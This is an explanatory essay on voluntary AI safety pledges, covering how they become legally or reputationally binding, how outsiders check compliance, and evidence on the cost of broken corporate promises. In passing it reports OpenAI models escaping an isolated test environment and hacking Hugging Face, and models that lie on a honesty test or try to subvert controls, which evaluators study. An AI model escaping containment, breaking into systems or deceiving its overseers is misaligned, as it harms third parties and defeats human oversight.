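# Public Safety Pledges: Their Reputational and Legal Consequences, and How They Become Binding

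## What a public safety pledge is and how it can come to bind

A public safety pledge is a company's public promise, not required by law, to do or refrain from doing something for safety. Makers of chemicals, toys, cars and medicines have long made such pledges, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers now often make them too. In one of the best known, the White House announced on July 21, 2023 that seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with building weapons, and to publish reports on the models' capabilities and limits. Fifteen companies eventually signed, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

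The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists the eight promises, which the companies intend to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. The announcement included no means of enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's note, makes that point but warns that a company that broke its promises could still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business conduct.

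A company can usually make, change or drop a safety pledge without breaking any law. But the pledge is public, and other people can use it against the company in ways the company does not control.

### How a pledge differs from a contract, a standard and a law

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documents of all four kinds, and its *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes them together. The pledge is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It is a safety framework, meaning an AI developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic wrote the policy itself and rewrote it in February 2026 without needing anyone's consent.

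The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a contract as an agreement between parties that imposes legally binding obligations. Anthropic's terms of service are a contract. Customers accept them and in return own what the models produce for them. Contract law ordinarily requires a second party who gives something in exchange, and the Responsible Scaling Policy has no such party.

An outside body writes a technical standard, and firms choose whether to follow it. Anthropic holds a certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Following the standard is as voluntary as making a pledge, but Anthropic cannot edit the text, and an accredited outsider checks compliance. Finally, in December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models. That document closely resembles the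 Responsible Scaling Policy, but state law requires it.

Some reassuring statements are not pledges, because they describe a product as it stands and promise nothing about future conduct. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and The New Indian Express' *'Utter disregard for the risk to human life'* reports that the complaint opens with a company web page describing ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind". A description like this can be false on the day a company publishes it, whereas a promise proves false only later, and the company can answer that it meant the promise at the time. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users of the product's safety. OpenAI, answering suits that eight states filed in October, said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

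### Why companies make pledges

The reason companies give most readily for making safety pledges is to reassure the public. The White House document gives "ensuring public confidence in AI" as one reason for red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults. Public confidence in one company depends partly on how others behave. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. If so, a company has reason to want its rivals to make pledges too.

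Staff are also an audience for safety pledges. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance after employees protested against Project Maven, its work for the US military. The newsletter The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He later said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

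A pledge can also signal quality. Customers cannot inspect a model for hidden dangers, so they rely on a promise instead. Economists would add that the signal is informative only if a careless firm would find the same promise burdensome. A promise to test every major release with outside experts may meet that condition, but any firm can easily promise to "prioritize" safety.

Companies seldom admit to making a pledge in order to hold off regulation, so the evidence for that motive is indirect. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* observed that the companies that signed the White House commitments agreed only to those they wanted, and that the list seemed to contain nothing about the data used to train models. This could reflect an attempt to hold off regulation, but it could equally reflect a first negotiation over a subject that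 nobody yet understood well. The White House document also describes the commitments as a step toward legislation.

The wish to shape later rules is easier to document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company had hoped its policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals copied the policy and governments then drew on it for laws. Anthropic judged that both hopes had largely come true. A third hope, that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade others to act, failed in its view because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. These are the company's judgments of its own policy, though its admission of failure makes the rest somewhat easier to believe.

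### The legal terms

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, whose models had escaped from an isolated test environment in July and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. An attorney general is a government's chief lawyer, and every US state has one who can sue companies on the state's behalf. Bonta started the civil case by filing a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff (the party that sues) sets out the alleged wrongs and the remedy sought. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large.

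A complaint does not prove its allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

If a judge lets such a case proceed, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. This stage, called discovery, is often an outsider's only way to learn whether a company kept a promise about its internal conduct. A jury trial ends in a verdict, the jury's decision on the facts. Many cases end earlier in a settlement, an agreement to resolve the dispute without a trial, often for a payment and usually with no admission of fault. A settlement shows what the defendant was willing to give up to end the case, so it is weak evidence that the defendant broke the law.

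A court can issue an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something or, less often, to do something. It can award damages, which a losing defendant pays to the plaintiff as compensation or punishment. It can also impose a civil penalty, which the defendant pays to the state for breaking a statute. Legislatures often set these penalties per violation. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers unlawful.

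Whether a safety statement can support a legal case also depends on two more terms, materiality and puffery. The FTC (1983), in a policy statement it still applies, treats a practice as deceptive if a material representation or omission is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or, for an investor, the decision to buy or sell. Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on, and courts reject legal claims based on it. In *On Puffery*, the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2019) objected that judges base this doctrine on unsupported beliefs about what consumers ignore. She argued that they should instead ask which statements are too hard to test for truth in court.

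In its commentary on the White House list of pledges, Kelley Drye conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave wiggle room, but considered the promises to test models and report their limits definite enough to enforce.

### Why most of the cases are American

Most lawsuits over safety pledges come from the United States, partly because so many people there can bring them. Besides the FTC, the attorneys general of every state and the District of Columbia can enforce consumer protection law, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* explains, and they can demand documents before they sue. Private plaintiffs can join in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group.

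The other reason is a shortage of US statutes. When the seven companies signed in 2023, the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive AI law, while party politics often blocked legislation in Washington. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that voluntary promises might therefore be the strongest tool available in the United States. In January 2025, an executive order revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). When a regulator has no safety rule to enforce, the company's own statements are the natural basis for a lawsuit.

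### The routes by which a pledge gains force

The routes differ in who can use them and in what those people can get.

| Route | Who can act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, employees, the press, governments | Lost sales, departures, political pressure; no court order |
| Consumer deception law | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | Injunctions, money back for consumers, civil penalties |
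| Investor claims | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets | Damages for investment losses, civil penalties, injunctions |
| Negligence | People who suffered harm | Damages |
| Contract | The other party to the agreement | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
| Adoption by competitors | Rival firms, trade bodies, large customers | A common practice that courts may treat as evidence of reasonable care |
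| Codification | Legislatures and regulators | A binding duty on every company the law covers |

Reputation can enforce a pledge without lawyers, but only while someone is checking whether the company keeps it. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford argued that a company that backslides risks public outrage and government action, but may face almost no immediate consequences if nobody tries to hold it to account. His example is Google, which formally removed its promise on weapons and surveillance in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

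Deception law gives officials a firmer basis for action. The FTC has already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs, so it has experience with promises to observe voluntary codes. The FTC (2025) explains that it can order a company to stop a deceptive practice, but that civil penalties generally follow only if the company then violates the order or had already broken a formal FTC rule. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, came after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties in their first suit, as Florida is doing. A deception claim based on a promise made at the White House may be weak because few people choose a chatbot after reading a government document. The claim is easier to bring if the company repeats the promise on its own website, as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI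 did in 2023.

Investors' legal claims become more important as AI companies sell shares to the public. A company is liable to prospective investors for the statements in its prospectus, while safety statements in an interview carry little legal risk. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to risks.

People who suffered harm can sue for negligence. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026; OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. To win, plaintiffs must show that the company fell below the standard of care, the caution that the law expects from a reasonable firm. A pledge can count even against a company that never made it, because courts look at what similar firms ordinarily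 do, Wildeford points out, and a practice that began as one company's promise may become common enough to set the standard. A contract claim is more direct but open to fewer people, because only someone with an agreement containing the promise can enforce it.

Competitors can strengthen a pledge by copying it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. But when one company relaxes its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same.

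Codification, the writing of a voluntary practice into binding law, removes that temptation by covering firms that never promised anything. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal aviation rules. Anthropic sees a similar sequence in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which call on frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The law may take over only part of what a company had promised. Anthropic still maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside its SB 53 framework to state what it thinks best practice should be where that goes beyond or differs from the legal requirements.

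## Working out what was promised and whether it was kept

Anyone who wants to hold a company to a pledge first needs its exact words and the date the company published them. The date matters for the 2023 White House commitments because they exist in two versions. In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model. A small developer whose new model beat its last one but trailed GPT-4 would have had to test and report on that model under the September wording but not under the July wording.

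*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that companies also retire web pages and bury documents several layers deep. It is safest to save a dated copy at once, preferably in a public web archive, so that the wording is harder to dispute later. The National Archives keeps the September text in its archived copy of the Biden White House website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to AI companies' own policies.

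### Reading the White House text

Once readers have the text, they can separate what the companies said they would do from what they hoped for. The firmest language in the White House document concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which includes giving access only to staff whose jobs require it and setting up a program to detect insider threats. An investigator with access to the company could check each of these. The language is looser toward the end, where companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and "agree to support" research on problems such as climate change.

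The verb in a pledge can mislead when read alone. Under the second commitment, companies "commit to establish or join" a forum on AI safety, which "can" then help them share information about dangers. A company that joined and never shared anything would still have kept the firmest promise in that paragraph. The promise to publish reports on new models is similarly loose. The reports "should" include safety evaluations, but only as far as it is responsible to disclose them, and the company decides how far that is.

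The next step is to identify the trigger, the event that creates a duty. A major or significant public release triggers the duties to red-team and to publish a report, so neither duty applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

Many disputes over later pledges are about whether the condition that triggers a commitment has been met. Google's safety framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations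 applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Even if that inference is wrong, it is hard to see how such a jump could fall short of a "material increase". OpenAI and its critics had a similar argument over whether the wording of its policy required extra safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

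In the September text, the commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company has produced. A cheaper, smaller model released a month after the flagship is therefore not covered, even if far more people use it. The text includes no measure of overall power, so each company judges whether its new model qualifies. Promises that do not mention models, such as the one to join a forum, apply regardless.

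The scope of a pledge can also be disputed when its text looks clear. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher treats the release as ignoring the rule, and argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts on its own.

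The White House text has no deadlines. Companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, but a company that has none can always say it is still working on one. A deadline makes a breach much easier to prove. xAI set itself a deadline for a full safety framework under the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and outsiders could see that it missed the deadline by six months.

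The text does not specify who decides whether a company has tested enough, so the company decides. It also has no amendment clause and does not require a signatory to announce a change of mind. A company that wrote its own pledge has even more freedom to change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause development.

The companies only "intend" the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues arrives, so a company that stopped early could say that its plans had changed. The expiry clause also does not specify whose regulations count, so a company might argue that California's SB 53 has now replaced the pledge. A critic could answer that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and not with watermarks or research on bias, so at most part of the pledge has lapsed. Under the text, the pledge did not expire when the Biden administration ended, and President Trump's order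 revoking Biden's AI safety requirements left the companies' commitments in place.

### Turning the pledge into a checklist

A reader who has found the duties can rewrite them as yes-or-no questions. In the most thorough attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they turned one sentence in the seventh commitment into four questions, asking whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024, had published by the end of that year.

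Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people guessing on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so the figure also shows how much room the wording leaves for honest disagreement.

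The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had had only five months to act. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the paper's scores for individual companies average 17%.) No company met all of the weight-security indicators, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a program against insider threats.

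High scores need to be read as carefully as low ones. Companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, the best result for any commitment, because half of them made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

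The deeper problem is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, got the same zero as a company that did nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting the abilities and limits of models, promised publication. Some zeros may not reflect a lapse, because a few signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect. The researchers accept that their scores do not distinguish silence from failure, but they defend the method by arguing that companies that made their promises in public should show in public how they keep them.

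Asking the companies directly did not settle the matter. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to report on each promise by number. Amazon (2025) replied with a general statement about how it protects customers' data but did not mention model weights. Google answered by number. On weights, it wrote that its models stay within its own infrastructure under a company-wide security framework, and it listed industry projects it had joined. It did not say whether it had a program against insider threats.

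A checklist also can't show whether a promise changed anything. Some of OpenAI's 25 points may reflect things it would have done anyway. The researchers therefore recommend that companies publish what they did about each commitment six months after making it, so that outsiders can tell new conduct from old.

### What an independent scorecard adds

The 2025 study covered a single point in time, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers repeatedly. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert could decide how to weigh the indicators within an area, and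 the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
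| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Unlike the White House study, the index measures companies mostly against what its reviewers think a careful developer ought to do, whatever the companies have promised. A company that promised little could keep every promise and still earn a D. Mistral, a French developer whose models users can download and modify, came last. It told AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some force because some of the indicators have little to do with safe conduct, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

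The index is most useful for checking a pledge because of the evidence it collects, including the companies' answers to the survey. It also identifies gaps that matter to readers trying to find out who makes the decisions. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. But the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index also does not grade the protection of model weights, the promise that scored lowest in the earlier scorecard in 2025, because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

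### Evaluators with access to internal data

Checking a promise about a company's internal conduct requires access to the company. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise. At the end of September, six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to let an independent outsider assess whether their safety controls work, but, as Business Standard's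 *US AI accord* pointed out, they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

Anthropic set out the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture as off limits to them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

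Outside evaluators can see evidence that people compiling scorecards cannot get. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests, monitoring data and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic shared some of this material with METR, which reviewed part of the report and tried to mark the conclusions that drew on non-public evidence. Readers cannot check that evidence, so they have to trust METR on those conclusions.

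How much METR's word can be trusted depends on its independence. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check the company, and notes that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. But Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, as does OpenAI.

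OpenAI announced narrower terms on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors, though Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, with access to a few models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

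Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that a gap exists, which they could not learn from the 2025 checklist.

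Several researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

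In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program but judged that it does not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, though it plausibly meets the looser White House Accord. OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and left out the pledge. A reader who had saved only the Accord would conclude that OpenAI had kept its word.

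## What a broken pledge costs in reputation

Proof that a company broke a pledge does not hurt the company until somebody acts on it. For the company to suffer through its reputation, people must notice the breach, blame the company for it, and withhold something they would otherwise have given it, such as their business, labor or money.

Reputation often fails to enforce AI pledges because outsiders can't agree that a company has broken one. After Google's reply about Deep Think, they were still arguing over whether the company had breached its framework, and few people will cancel a subscription over the meaning of "material". Blame can also spread across the industry, as Anthropic warned its investors, so the company at fault bears only part of the damage. Chemical makers had the same problem, which led them to adopt a joint code, Responsible Care.

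Many of the people a safety pledge protects are also not customers of the company that made it, so they cannot respond to a broken pledge by taking their business elsewhere. For example, someone who might die in an engineered epidemic may have no account with the company whose model helped to design it. These people can still vote, complain or sue.

Customers who can take their business elsewhere often don't. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which researchers showed households information about companies and then tracked what the households bought. Participants said they were interested in a company's social and environmental record. In the two weeks after seeing a company's report on that record, they bought its product 1.2% more often. Hearing about its social activities raised purchases by 0.3%. Both effects had vanished by the third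 or fourth week. The experiment tested rewards for good conduct, and anger at bad conduct may last longer, but the results are a reason not to treat what people tell pollsters as a forecast of what they will do.

### Measuring the loss from share prices

The best evidence on what misconduct costs a firm comes from the stock market. When investors learn of misconduct, they mark down the firm's shares by roughly the amount they expect it to cost. Economists measure this with an event study. They estimate from earlier trading how closely the firm's shares follow the market, predict how the shares would have moved that day without the news, and compare the prediction with the actual movement. They call the difference the abnormal return.

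Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion when a newspaper reports that it broke the law. The market rises 1% that day, and the firm's shares would normally have risen by the same amount, but they fall 3%. The abnormal return is −4%, so shareholders have lost $400 million. If fines, damages and cleanup eventually cost the firm $250 million, the other $150 million is the estimate of lost reputation. This covers the sales investors expect the firm to lose and the worse terms they expect it to get from lenders and suppliers. If those expenses had come to $400 million, the estimate would be zero, even though shareholders had lost the same amount.

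This method counts whatever loss remains after subtracting legal costs as reputational, so any error in estimating those costs also distorts the reputational figure. A share price may barely react to a verdict because investors expected it months before, and anyone interpreting the market's response to the jury verdict against Meta has to allow for that. The method works only for firms with traded shares, which excluded Anthropic until it moved to go public in late 2026.

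### Why fraud costs more than pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 US federal enforcement actions for false accounting begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value as news of the misconduct came out. The researchers had to make one more subtraction than in the example above, because a firm with inflated accounts was never worth its old price. They attributed about a quarter of the loss to investors correcting their view of the firm's finances, 8.8% to expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation.

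A firm worth $100 before the news would have lost about $9 of value that never existed, a little over $3 to legal penalties and $25 to the damage to its reputation. Regulators and courts imposed fines or settlements on the firm itself in only 231 of the 585 cases, and legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The paper uses these figures to argue against the popular belief that companies get away lightly with cooking their books. It notes that its results cover only firms that were caught, and that nobody knows how many were not.

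The same method gives a very different result for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms accused of breaking environmental law lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, published under the same title, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by 1.69% on average at the first report of an allegation. In cases that the press reported before any settlement, about a fifth of the shareholders' loss looked like lost reputation, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

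Mirova objects that the data end before social media and before investors paid much attention to the environment, either of which may have made a bad reputation more damaging. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, partly tested this by reproducing the original result and then repeating the analysis on more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the recent cases, and the reputational penalty was still indistinguishable from zero on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the size of the firms paying them.

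The reputational cost depends on who gets hurt. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution study, gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but the company's customers get the same plated metal as before and have no direct reason to pay less for it. By contrast, a firm that cheats its customers loses their repeat business, and one that cheats its employees or suppliers has to pay more for labor and materials. Accounting fraud hurts investors, whose money the firm will need again.

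Trading partners may still care about harm to strangers. The 1999 paper also gives the opposing arguments: customers may boycott a polluter out of conviction, and towns may refuse to let it build there. If a firm falsifies its environmental records, customers may also wonder what else it has falsified. This matters most for pledges, because a broken promise reflects on the firm's honesty as well as its conduct. But if such effects were large, they should have appeared in the share prices.

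A chatbot company that breaks a promise to parents to protect children harms its own customers, but a company that breaks a promise to keep its models from escaping or helping to build weapons mostly endangers strangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a different company, and the evidence from pollution suggests that OpenAI's customers would punish that less than a fault that exposed their own data. Reputational penalties are therefore likely to be weakest for catastrophic risks, which AI companies' safety frameworks are mainly about.

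In the fraud study, however, the reputational loss was larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings that a company will stand behind its product and treat its partners fairly. A company selling AI models that customers cannot inspect depends heavily on such understandings. If customers start to judge how well the company keeps its other promises by whether it keeps its safety pledge, a breach could cost it more than the pollution studies imply.

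### What happened to climate targets that expired in 2020

A missed climate target is closer to a broken voluntary promise than fraud or pollution is. Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount by 2020, though no law required it. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined what happened to these promises, using companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

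Of 1,041 firms with targets ending in 2020, 88 (9%) failed to meet them and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, according to CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets*. The other 633 succeeded. The business news site Trellis reverses the numbers for success and failure. The pandemic cut many firms' emissions in 2020 and probably helped some of them meet their targets.

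A target disappeared when the company stopped reporting on it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the 2020 target but contained two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The researchers were able to check 117 of the vanished targets and found that the companies would have missed 63% of them. If the same proportion holds for all 320, companies missed about 290 targets rather than 88, which is more than a quarter of the sample.

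The researchers found almost no sign that firms were penalized for missing their targets. Announcing the targets, however, had brought firms better press coverage and higher ratings for their environmental and social conduct.

The exceptions were firms whose failures reached the news. Trellis reports share-price falls and shareholder proposals at two companies after press coverage. Two companies are too few to show what publicity does, and journalists may have picked the worst failures. Still, these cases suggest that the other firms escaped damage mainly because nobody noticed their failures. These pledges had numerical targets and deadlines, and the companies reported on them to an outside body. The White House AI commitments have no such targets, deadlines or reporting, so breaches of them should be even harder to notice.

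### Whether people punish a broken promise more than no promise

A company deciding whether to make a pledge has to compare breaking it with never having made it. Psychologists have run many experiments on a similar question about individuals. They give participants a story about someone's misdeed and vary whether the person had earlier spoken up for the value it violated. Participants usually judge the same misdeed more harshly when the person had spoken up for that value.

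In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017) suspected that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their morals, more than for being inconsistent or weak-willed. In a series of experiments, people who condemned a wrong gave others the impression that they didn't commit it, and did so more convincingly than people who simply claimed to behave well. Participants accordingly thought worse of hypocrites than of people who lied outright about their own morals. One of the studies had 619 participants, who each read four scenarios, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

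The last experiment, the most useful one for companies, tested "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a behavior but admitted to it themselves. Participants did not think badly of them, although their conduct contradicted their words as much as other hypocrites' did. If people judge companies the same way, a developer that announces it can no longer keep a promise should damage its reputation less than one that quietly deletes the promise. A company that criticizes its rivals' safety record should also damage its reputation more by breaking a pledge than one that only describes its own tests.

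Admitting in advance that a pledge has limits may not protect a company's reputation. Huppert and colleagues studied people who take nuanced moral positions, such as admitting that lying is sometimes acceptable. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, hypocrisy hurts a person's reputation, but admitting to moral nuance is "even worse". A company that writes "we will pause if we can afford to" may therefore look worse on the day of publication than one that promises to pause and later does not. This could help explain why companies publish firmer promises than they can be sure of keeping.

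Experiments in which people judge companies rather than individuals have found much the same. Participants who learn that a firm's conduct contradicts its public statements call it hypocritical and say they are less willing to buy from it or work for it. A firm with a good reputation loses more than one with a bad reputation. Questionnaire answers may overstate these effects, though, since the households in the Chicago experiment also said they cared more than their shopping showed.

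Laboratory participants punish broken promises, but the firms that missed their climate targets went unpunished. These findings are compatible, because experimenters tell every participant about both the promise and the breach. Outside the laboratory, someone has to remember the promise, find out what the company did, and tell enough people. From the two sets of evidence together, I would guess that breaking a pledge hurts a company's reputation more than making no pledge only when a journalist, a regulator or a rival does these things.

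### The Pentagon's answer to a promise Anthropic kept

Keeping a promise tested Anthropic's reputation in 2026. The company does not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract without those restrictions. Anthropic refused and made its objections public.

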